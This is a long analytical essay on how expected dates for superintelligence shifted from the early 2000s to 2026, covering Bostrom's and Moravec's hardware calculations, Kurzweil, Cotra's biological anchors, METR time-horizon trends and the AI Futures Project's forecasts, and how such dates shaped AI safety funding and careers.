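# Expected dates for superintelligence since the early 2000s, and their effect on AI safety strategy

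## The people, the terms and the question

Expected dates for superintelligence are forecasts of when machines will become much smarter than the best human minds. Researchers were publishing such guesses by the end of the 1950s. Around 2000, a small community of writers, programmers and donors began to treat them as a practical matter, because someone who expects such a machine in ten years has reason to do different work, and perhaps lead a different life, than someone who expects it in eighty.

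The dates this community expected moved much later, then earlier again. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a self-taught programmer of twenty, set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for finishing an AI that could improve itself until it surpassed people. In July of that year, he and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *2011 Survey Results* reports a survey of 1,090 readers of LessWrong, a forum that grew out of his blog posts. The median answer for the year of the Singularity was 2080, and a quarter of the answers were 2150 or later. *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology of the field, records a rise in the odds people gave to near dates after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

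The 2010 and 2080 dates come from different people, so the difference between them does not show one group changing its mind. Yudkowsky set 2010 as a deadline and wrote that it was not the most likely date. He thought nanotechnology was more likely than AI to wipe out humanity, and he wanted to finish AI before that could happen. The survey respondents had an average age of 27, and only 43 of them worked in AI. Those with the closest ties to the forum gave earlier dates than the rest. Still, Yudkowsky must have thought it possible to finish by 2010, whereas by 2011 three quarters of the forum's answers put the event at 2050 or later.

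The two questions are why the expected dates moved, and how far this changed what people worked on, what they funded and how they planned their own lives. The second is harder to answer because plans that changed after the dates did may have changed for another reason. An organisation can run out of money, hire different people, or conclude that its old approach would fail no matter when superintelligence arrived.

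### Terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open whether the intellect runs on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it has experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which manage tasks beyond any individual but do worse than one person at many others. Bostrom's example was real-time conversation, which the scientific community cannot hold.

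Human-level AI is a lower bar than superintelligence, and studies define it differently. Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, according to *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, which collects evidence on AI forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes a 1972 survey with a looser definition, a computer with the intelligence of a human adult. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a later name for roughly the same thing, an AI that works across many kinds of task. Mark Gubrud probably used the phrase first, in a 1997 discussion of fully automated military production, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*, a list of forecasts.

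To get a date for superintelligence from a date for human-level AI, a forecaster must also assume how long the remaining step takes. Yudkowsky expected the machine to take that step itself. His "seed AI" would start out less intelligent than a human, redesign itself to be more intelligent, and then use its added intelligence to redesign itself again. In his plan, "the Singularity" meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence; many writers also use the word for the rapid change they expect to follow. The Singularity Institute used "Friendly AI" to mean advanced AI whose goals are good for people. Researchers now speak of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend.

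In this literature, a timeline is a person's or group's expectation of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Forecasters often summarize it as a median date. For one person this is the year by which they judge arrival 50% likely, and for a group it is the middle answer. Groups report the median rather than the mean because a few enormous answers can make the mean useless, as happened with the 2011 LessWrong answers.

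"50% by 2040" and "2040, if it happens at all" can describe very different beliefs, because the second sets aside the possibility that human-level AI never arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, a 20% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2100, a 10% chance of arriving later, and a 40% chance of never arriving. The total chance of arrival reaches 50% in 2100. Assuming it does arrive, however, the median date is 2040, because 30 of the 60 percentage points for arrival fall by then. The same beliefs therefore give two dates sixty years apart. A forecaster who sees a 55% chance that it never arrives has no date by which arrival is 50% likely, but can still give a median date that assumes arrival.

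Respondents to the 2011 LessWrong survey read its question both ways. That year, Bostrom's institute at Oxford asked a more careful question, which AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* reproduces. Respondents were to assume that no global catastrophe halted progress, and they could answer "never". The resulting dates therefore take into account every way the machine might fail to arrive except a catastrophe.

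### The groups

The earliest group consisted of transhumanists, who hope that technology will carry people beyond the limits of human bodies and minds. In the 1990s they argued about the future on the Extropians mailing list. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had supplied much of their vocabulary in a 1993 essay on the coming "technological singularity". On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced his plan to the list and said the target was 2010, "assuming we get started soon". A second list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), followed on 6 February, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its main subjects included superintelligent AI and threats to human survival.

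The Singularity Institute grew out of these lists. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI now says that its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem. For a while the Institute pursued both aims. When it obtained its tax exemption, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* listed Friendly AI among the Institute's subjects and still gave its long-term purpose as bringing about the Singularity directly. MIRI today calls for a complete halt to AI development until somebody has solved alignment.

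Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, which gave the subject a place in academic philosophy. In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky posted on reasoning, morality and AI. LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009, grew out of those posts. In the 2011 survey of its readers, more than a quarter of respondents had come from *Overcoming Bias*, but most had arrived by other routes, including 18% who came through Yudkowsky's serial novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Only 16.5% chose unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most, slightly fewer than the 17.8% who chose an engineered pandemic.

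Funding came later, much of it from effective altruists, who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good with their donations and careers. They were cautious at first. GiveWell (2010), which evaluates charities for donors, saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell's offshoot Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and became one of the field's main funders. During the 2010s, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation founded in Oxford in 2011, steered many young graduates towards the field.

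### Earlier predictions

By 2000, the deadlines in older forecasts had passed or were about to. Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years a computer with a billion bits of storage would be able to pose as a human in written conversation, which he called the imitation game, so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. That is a much smaller feat than human-level AI. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers usually date the line to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He also shows that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services, so Simon was predicting less than the quotation suggests out of context. In 1965 the mathematician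 I. J. Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Such a machine would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1959 Good had estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if anyone built one within a century. That gives a range of 1972 to 1989 and is a conditional date of the kind described above. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years.

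Members of the Extropians list knew this history. Sullivan (1997) wrote *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* because "so many predictions are being made on this list". It reviews four forecasts that Simon and his colleague Allen Newell published in 1958, including one that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Sullivan judged this forecast arguably fulfilled after 39 years, when an IBM machine beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The record up to then did not settle whether to take the result as a warning against forecasts from enthusiasts or as a sign that the enthusiasts had the direction right and the speed wrong.

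### What the evidence can show

A calculated date has the advantage that anyone can redo the calculation. Bostrom used estimates of the brain's computing power, the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 1997 and a doubling time of 12 or 18 months to calculate when supercomputers would match the brain. His low and high estimates for the brain differ by a factor of a thousand, but a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the difference moves the date by only ten to fifteen years. The result is a date for hardware. The date of human-level AI also depends on when somebody will know how to program it, which can't be calculated from a doubling time.

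Personal predictions show what people were willing to state under their own names. A prediction may be a best guess, a warning or, as with Yudkowsky's date of 2010, a target. The predictions are also less independent of one another than they look. Contractors working with MIRI collected 65 published forecasts, and Muehlhauser found that 46 of them came from three sources: the first generation of AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s mailing lists, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He suspected that searchers with other social networks would have found a different set.

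Surveys avoid some of this by putting one question to many people at once, but the answers still depend on who is asked. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists polls going back to 1972 and warns that several of the groups probably over-represent people who expect human-level AI soon. One sample was the audience at an AGI conference, where few people were likely to think AGI was unachievable. A survey is good evidence of what a group believed in a given year, but weaker evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

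Audits compare old forecasts with events, but Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that forecasters often stated their long-range predictions too imprecisely for anyone to judge them. Dates for superintelligence are also hard to audit because, until it exists, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, while forecasts that are far too late can't yet be scored. A long run of failed early dates is therefore consistent with superintelligence being centuries away or only a year away.

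Calculations, predictions, surveys and audits all bear on the dates themselves. Finding out whether a date changed what anyone did requires strategy documents and testimony, and opinions on this differ sharply. The LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* is one of the bluntest statements of the view that dates mattered. It claims that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists of Oxford had bad timelines and bad estimates of the danger, and that these beliefs "were in control of funding". The post invites readers to refute this, and a fair test needs documents from that period that give the funders' reasons.

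A strategy document is most useful when its writers explain their choices. In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky called for a whole open-source industry because, he argued, a private team would be too slow for a 2010 deadline. Within about a year he had gone back to a private team, explaining that he now understood seed AI better and that it might need fewer resources than he had thought. Without that explanation, a historian could easily have attributed the second change to a new timeline. Strategy documents have their own bias, since organisations often write them with donors in mind, and urgency helps to raise money.

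Personal testimony can cover decisions that no organisation writes down, such as a change of career or a choice about savings, but people give it in hindsight, and those whose decisions turned out well are easier to find. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls acquaintances who committed their careers to AI when he thought it a pretty bad bet. They included Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. By Matthews's account, they were betting that the technology would be a very big deal, which a person could believe whether they expected superintelligence in 2030 or in 2080. Testimony is evidence about timelines when the witness names the date they expected and says what they would have done had they expected another.

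## Dates calculated from computing power and other trends

Around 2000, the most careful forecasts of human-level AI, like Bostrom's, estimated when hardware would be as fast as the brain and then added some time for the software. This method assumes that a computer needs about as much processing power as a brain to be as intelligent. That assumption would also explain why earlier predictions failed. According to Bostrom, the computers of the 1970s had about as much computing power as an insect, and the AI programs that ran on them were about as intelligent as one.

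### Bostrom's calculation

To get a high estimate for the brain, Bostrom multiplied four numbers. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, or a hundred billion. Each has about 5,000 synapses, the connections that carry signals between neurons. A synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and he allowed 5 bits of information for each signal:

10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

He rounded this to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be far lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and so duplicate one another's work. His low estimate, 10¹⁴, came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had compared the retina with computer vision programs.

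The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by that speed. The shorter of his two doubling times, 12 months, came from the most recent data.

| Estimate for the brain | Doublings from December 1997 | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 |
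| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | spring 2015 | start of 2024 |

Bostrom gives ranges of 2004 to 2008 and, for the high estimate, 2015 to 2024. The later range fits the unrounded product. The rounded figure of 10¹⁷ would give dates one to two years earlier.

These dates are for the world's best supercomputers, and Bostrom thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for machines as fast. He also doubted that Moore's law, the name for the regular doubling, had much predictive power beyond the next fifteen years or so. Both dates for the high estimate fall after that period. The low estimate assumes that programmers can imitate a group of 1,000 neurons with far less computation than simulating each neuron would take. Bostrom pointed out that they might learn how to do this only after building a complete artificial brain, which would be too late to reduce the computing power needed for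 the first one.

For the software, he proposed copying the way the brain learns. He argued that genes fix only part of the adult brain's wiring. Researchers had redirected visual input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, which then became sensitive to visual features. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex can help to read Braille. If the cortex is that flexible, programmers might need only a few learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input. HeSguessed that neuroscience would supply the rules and the structure in "something like fifteen years", around 2012, but called this "a wild guess". He based it mainly on the fact that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier. He expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI, because faster processors alone would double the machine's speed of thought every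 18 months, and one AI could copy skills directly from another.

Combined, these estimates give dates from 2012 to 2034. With the low hardware estimate, the date depends on the guess about neuroscience, which gives 2012. The high estimate, the slower doubling and a ten-year wait for access give 2034, close to the end of the "first third" of the century, the period the paper's abstract names for superhuman AI. The fifteen-year estimate for neuroscience had the least evidence behind it and could cause the largest error, because it could be wrong by decades. Bostrom also thought that backpropagation, the usual method of training artificial neural networks, worked poorly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with billions of adjustable connections, so they did not have to wait for neuroscientists to discover how the brain learns.

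In October 2005, in one of four postscripts to the paper, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's figure for the whole brain. That is 7.4 doublings in a little under eight years, or one every 12 to 13 months, so hardware had kept close to the faster of his two rates. He saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The high estimate was still about a thousand times greater than the speed reached, so the calculation had not failed, but anyone who had expected 10¹⁴ operations a second to be enough now had to explain what was missing. The top of the range had also risen. Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM, aimed to simulate part of the cortex in such detail that a whole brain would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Starting from Blue Gene/L, the same two doubling times imply that hardware would reach that speed between 2022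 and 2030.

In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He explained that he had outlined "the case for" such a date, and that somebody could also outline a case against it.

Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, used a two-year doubling time and still expected computers to reach the high estimate before 2019. That date assumes starting from a machine that IBM planned to finish around 2005. Starting from the fastest computer running in 2000, at about 10¹³ operations a second, the same doubling time gives about 2027. Bostrom had already become more cautious about the software. The paper omits his earlier fifteen-year guess and concludes only that human-level AI within fifty years is a possibility that deserves serious attention.

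### Moravec's and Kurzweil's versions

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, because biologists understood the retina well and engineers had written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

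Moravec and Bostrom used the same estimate of the brain's computing power, but Moravec's main date is about twenty years later than Bostrom's earliest. Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when human labor was plentiful and cheap. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their computers cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

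Moravec's earlier estimate was more hopeful. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* estimated that computers needed to be a million times more powerful to match humans, and suggested that the industry could close the gap in ten years. In 1998 Moravec blamed the slow progress on a lack of money. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories could afford only cheaper and cheaper ones, so their programs kept running at about a million instructions per second.

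In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) doubted that AI ability follows hardware so closely. Moravec's examples came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought progress there was limited by processing power, and had chosen problems where it was limited by how much a program knew. If they were right about the problems they chose, faster computers would not solve them. Moravec replied that computer power determined the rate of progress under the conditions of the time, and illustrated this with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers each have a workstation that performs 10⁸ instructions a second and doubles in power every year at the same cost, reaching 10¹⁴ in year 20. Ten researchers who each have a far bigger computer reach that level in year 14, but they must make all the discoveries themselves. Hanson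 answered that the model needed to state how many rounds of trial and error the work would take and what each would cost. Moravec had no such figures, so his date for hardware is a date for AI only if the programs are ready by then.

The scaling from retina to brain was a smaller problem. In the same commentary, Anders Sandberg, who later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated 10¹⁶ operations a second from the number of connections between columns of cells in the cortex. Moravec defended scaling by volume but admitted that the retina might do more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain. Computing power must double 6.6 times to make up a hundredfold difference, which takes seven to ten years at the rates Bostrom used.

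The inventor Ray Kurzweil had the boldest view of hardware. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶, and expected that much computing for $1,000 around 2023. He believed that the doubling time was itself shrinking, from three years in the first half of the twentieth century to about one year by 2000. He fitted this formula to the record, where S is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys:

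log₁₀ S = 6 × (20.4 / 6)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11

For 2000 the formula gives about 2.5 × 10⁹ and a doubling time of a little over 14 months, which falls to about 11 months by 2023. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 level, the formula would have reached the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ about four years later. Kurzweil's decision to count calculations of the kind neural networks use had a larger effect. He thought these were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations, and by his own account counting them brought the dates forward by about six years.

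*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the computing power needed to simulate a brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second if the simulation reproduces what each region does, and 10¹⁹ if it follows every neuron in detail. This thousandfold increase moves the date in his formula only from 2023 to about 2031.

In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil accepted that his forecast for software was more controversial than the one for hardware. He wanted engineers to scan the brain and copy its design. He thought the most practical way to capture the detail was to send robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries, which he expected to be possible by 2030. Yet in his book he predicted that computers would pass for human in conversation by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument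 that connects these dates: brain scanning and models of the brain were improving exponentially, so researchers would understand the brain in time. But Kurzweil never estimated how many years this would take, and exponential progress can still take a century to reach its goal.

According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil chose 2045 for the Singularity because he expected that by then the computing capacity industry builds in a year would be a billion times that of all human brains. AI Impacts could find no reason to expect the disruption then rather than in the early 2030s, when, on his figures, a year's production would already equal the capacity of all human brains. The calculation also assumes that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, but the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* gives 2049.

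### Biological anchors

In 2020 a Japanese supercomputer, Fugaku, passed 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Computers had reached Bostrom's high estimate for the brain within the period he had calculated, but human-level AI had not arrived. The same year Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that also used the brain as a yardstick, but to estimate the computation needed to train an AI system. She wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a program adjusts a network's connections over many examples, and training takes far more computation than running the finished system. According to *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page that covers the later debate, Cotra put running such a system at about 10¹⁶ operations a second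 and training it at around 10³³ operations in total. A computer just fast enough to run the system would need about three billion years to train it.

Cotra could not directly measure the computation needed to train a system that did not yet exist, so she estimated it using several comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the report's title. The lowest anchor, about 10²⁴ operations, is the computation a person's brain performs in the first thirty years of life, if it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history leading to humans. The anchors in between assume a network about as powerful as the brain and estimate its training computation from the way machine learning systems need more data as they grow. Cotra weighted the anchors, then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms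 and the amount a developer would be willing to spend. The result was a median date of about 2050.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She now thought AI could be transformative by automating research and development, without first matching people at everything, and that it might learn to do so from shorter training tasks, which need less computation. Progress in some areas had also surprised her. The choice of anchor affects her date far more than the estimate of the brain's computing power affected Bostrom's. Her anchors range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, or 56 doublings, so the date depends heavily on how she weights them, which is a matter of judgment.

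Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". According to *Hans Moravec*, Yudkowsky agreed that Moravec had overlooked the computation needed for training, but thought the deeper mistake was assuming that AGI needs as much processing power as the brain has. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI must do the same, or that it will arrive when computers become that efficient. In Yudkowsky's view, the computation an AI needs depends on what its designers know, so there is no fixed amount for hardware to reach, and a new idea could reduce the requirement by a factor that no biological comparison would reveal.

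Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the report was better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. If known methods would be enough with enough computation, better methods can only bring the date forward, so the calculation shows roughly how late it could be. This defence is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal, because a loose upper limit is a much weaker result than a median. Yudkowsky's comparison also has a weakness, because AI developers had found that more training computation improves their systems fairly regularly, and there is no similar relationship with watts.

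### The length of tasks

A newer method extends a trend in what AI can do, without using estimates based on the brain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives software and research tasks to skilled people and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

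METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were still improving fast and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

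Cotra, who has since moved to METR, underestimated the acceleration. In January 2026 the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that by early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) had acknowledged this shortage in January, when it revised its tasks.

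Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would have to double 7.4 times to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. Starting from early 2026, it would get there in spring 2028 if it grew tenfold a year, or in mid-2030 if it doubled every seven months, the original rate. Calculating these dates is easier than deciding what horizon would amount to human-level AI, or whether success on METR's tasks carries over to other work.

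Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, which at tenfold growth a year shifts a date by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a problem with the scale. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks hardly become harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth was easier to achieve for this reason, and a forecaster who gives every doubling equal weight will miss this.

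A more serious question is whether the results carry over to real work. According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from models' scores on a general index of AI ability with data that OpenAI and Google had released on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons on real work followed those on tests after a fixed delay, and both grew tenfold a year, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict, in which case the delay is not fixed.

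METR's own November results support this. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. A program can't check whether a research direction is good in the same way, but a forecast of superintelligence assumes that AI will be able to choose good ones.

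### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, combines such trends with an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Its April 2025 scenario, "AI 2027", describes AI taking over all coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. The scenario is detailed enough in its numbers for the group to use it for forecasting. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

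The group's later AI Futures Model begins with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first the group chose the METR time horizon that such an AI would need and calculated how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to reach it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit to "huge weaknesses" in this method. It is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether doublings of the time horizon will keep getting faster. If the target is 20 doublings away and the next one takes 3.6 months, reaching it would take six years at a constant pace, but less than three if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

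These choices had a visible effect in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after new data from METR. He had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

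In August, Lifland and colleagues switched to a method they preferred, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they take the part above 1, estimate how fast it doubles, and extend the trend to the level they expect of an Automated Coder. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2 after one doubling and 3 after the next. They also began to use AI companies' revenue as a check, and their dates hardly changed.

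The calculated dates changed a great deal in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had concluded that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their model with the fastest progress had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

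They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
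| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of AI improving its own software, by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

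The last date moves later if the runs must also match a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs. After weighing all the methods, everyone in the group thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The members gave chances of 35% to 65% that, before 2028, AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task, which comes close to the definition of superintelligence.

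Several of the six forecasts in the table use data from Anthropic or METR's assessment of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Lifland and colleagues call that assessment the biggest single reason for their change. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and much of its evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers cannot check the speed-up estimate that the group's extrapolation starts from, though they can redo the extrapolation itself.

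## Dates that individuals published

Few of the dates that shaped opinion in this community came with a calculation that a reader could redo. Most were personal statements. People who repeat them tend to remember the year but forget whether it was a forecast, a target or a date someone was only presenting the case for, as Bostrom did with the "first third" of the century.

### Vinge's range and Yudkowsky's targets

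In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named calendar years because, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely without being tested. Vinge based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware and gave no probability for it. His forecast covered not only AI but also people who gained superhuman intelligence through close links with computers or through biology. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a conference talk, kept the same schedule for what he considered the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

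Yudkowsky published several dates within a few years, and not all of them were forecasts. In a mailing list message, *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that AI researchers would succeed by 2020 if he was not running things, and said he would like to have it done by 2005. He wrote elsewhere that he did not "project" a date but had a "target date", and that a hundred million dollars a year would give him a reasonable chance of meeting the 2005 date.

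In January 2001 another subscriber, Jim Fehlinger, remarked that Yudkowsky's date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that his range still ran to 2020 but that 2025 now seemed absurdly late. He had once pictured the whole human race pooling its computing power to build a seed AI, but now believed that he could build one himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that neurons run at only about 200 steps a second, so the brain needs enormous numbers of them working at once to do what a fast chip can do one step at a time. At Bostrom's doubling times, that cut brings the date forward by ten to twenty years, which could account for the whole move from 2025 to 2008. Yudkowsky added that nanotechnology had advanced much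 faster than he expected, and that cognitive science and commercial AI had too, to a lesser extent.

Yudkowsky also gave a reason unrelated to technology. He had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to imagine ever drawing Social Security, the American state pension, and had begun asking when he would have to act if he wanted to act before the Singularity. The pension question depends on the date by which the Singularity will almost certainly have happened, whereas planning a project depends on the earliest date that is a real possibility. Part of the 27-year change could therefore have happened even if his expectations had stayed the same, because he was answering a different question.

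### Legg's estimate of 2028

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had predicted since 1999 that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) replaced that single year with a probability distribution that peaked at 2025, had a mean of 2028, and gave a 90% chance to the years 2018 to 2036. He explained that the mean was later than 2025 because of the probability he gave to the 2030s, not because he had grown more pessimistic. Legg later described the curve as log-normal, a shape with a long tail on the late side. Counting from the start of 2010, a log-normal curve with that peak and mean reaches 50% at about 2027, so the familiar figure of 2028 is his mean and falls slightly after his median.

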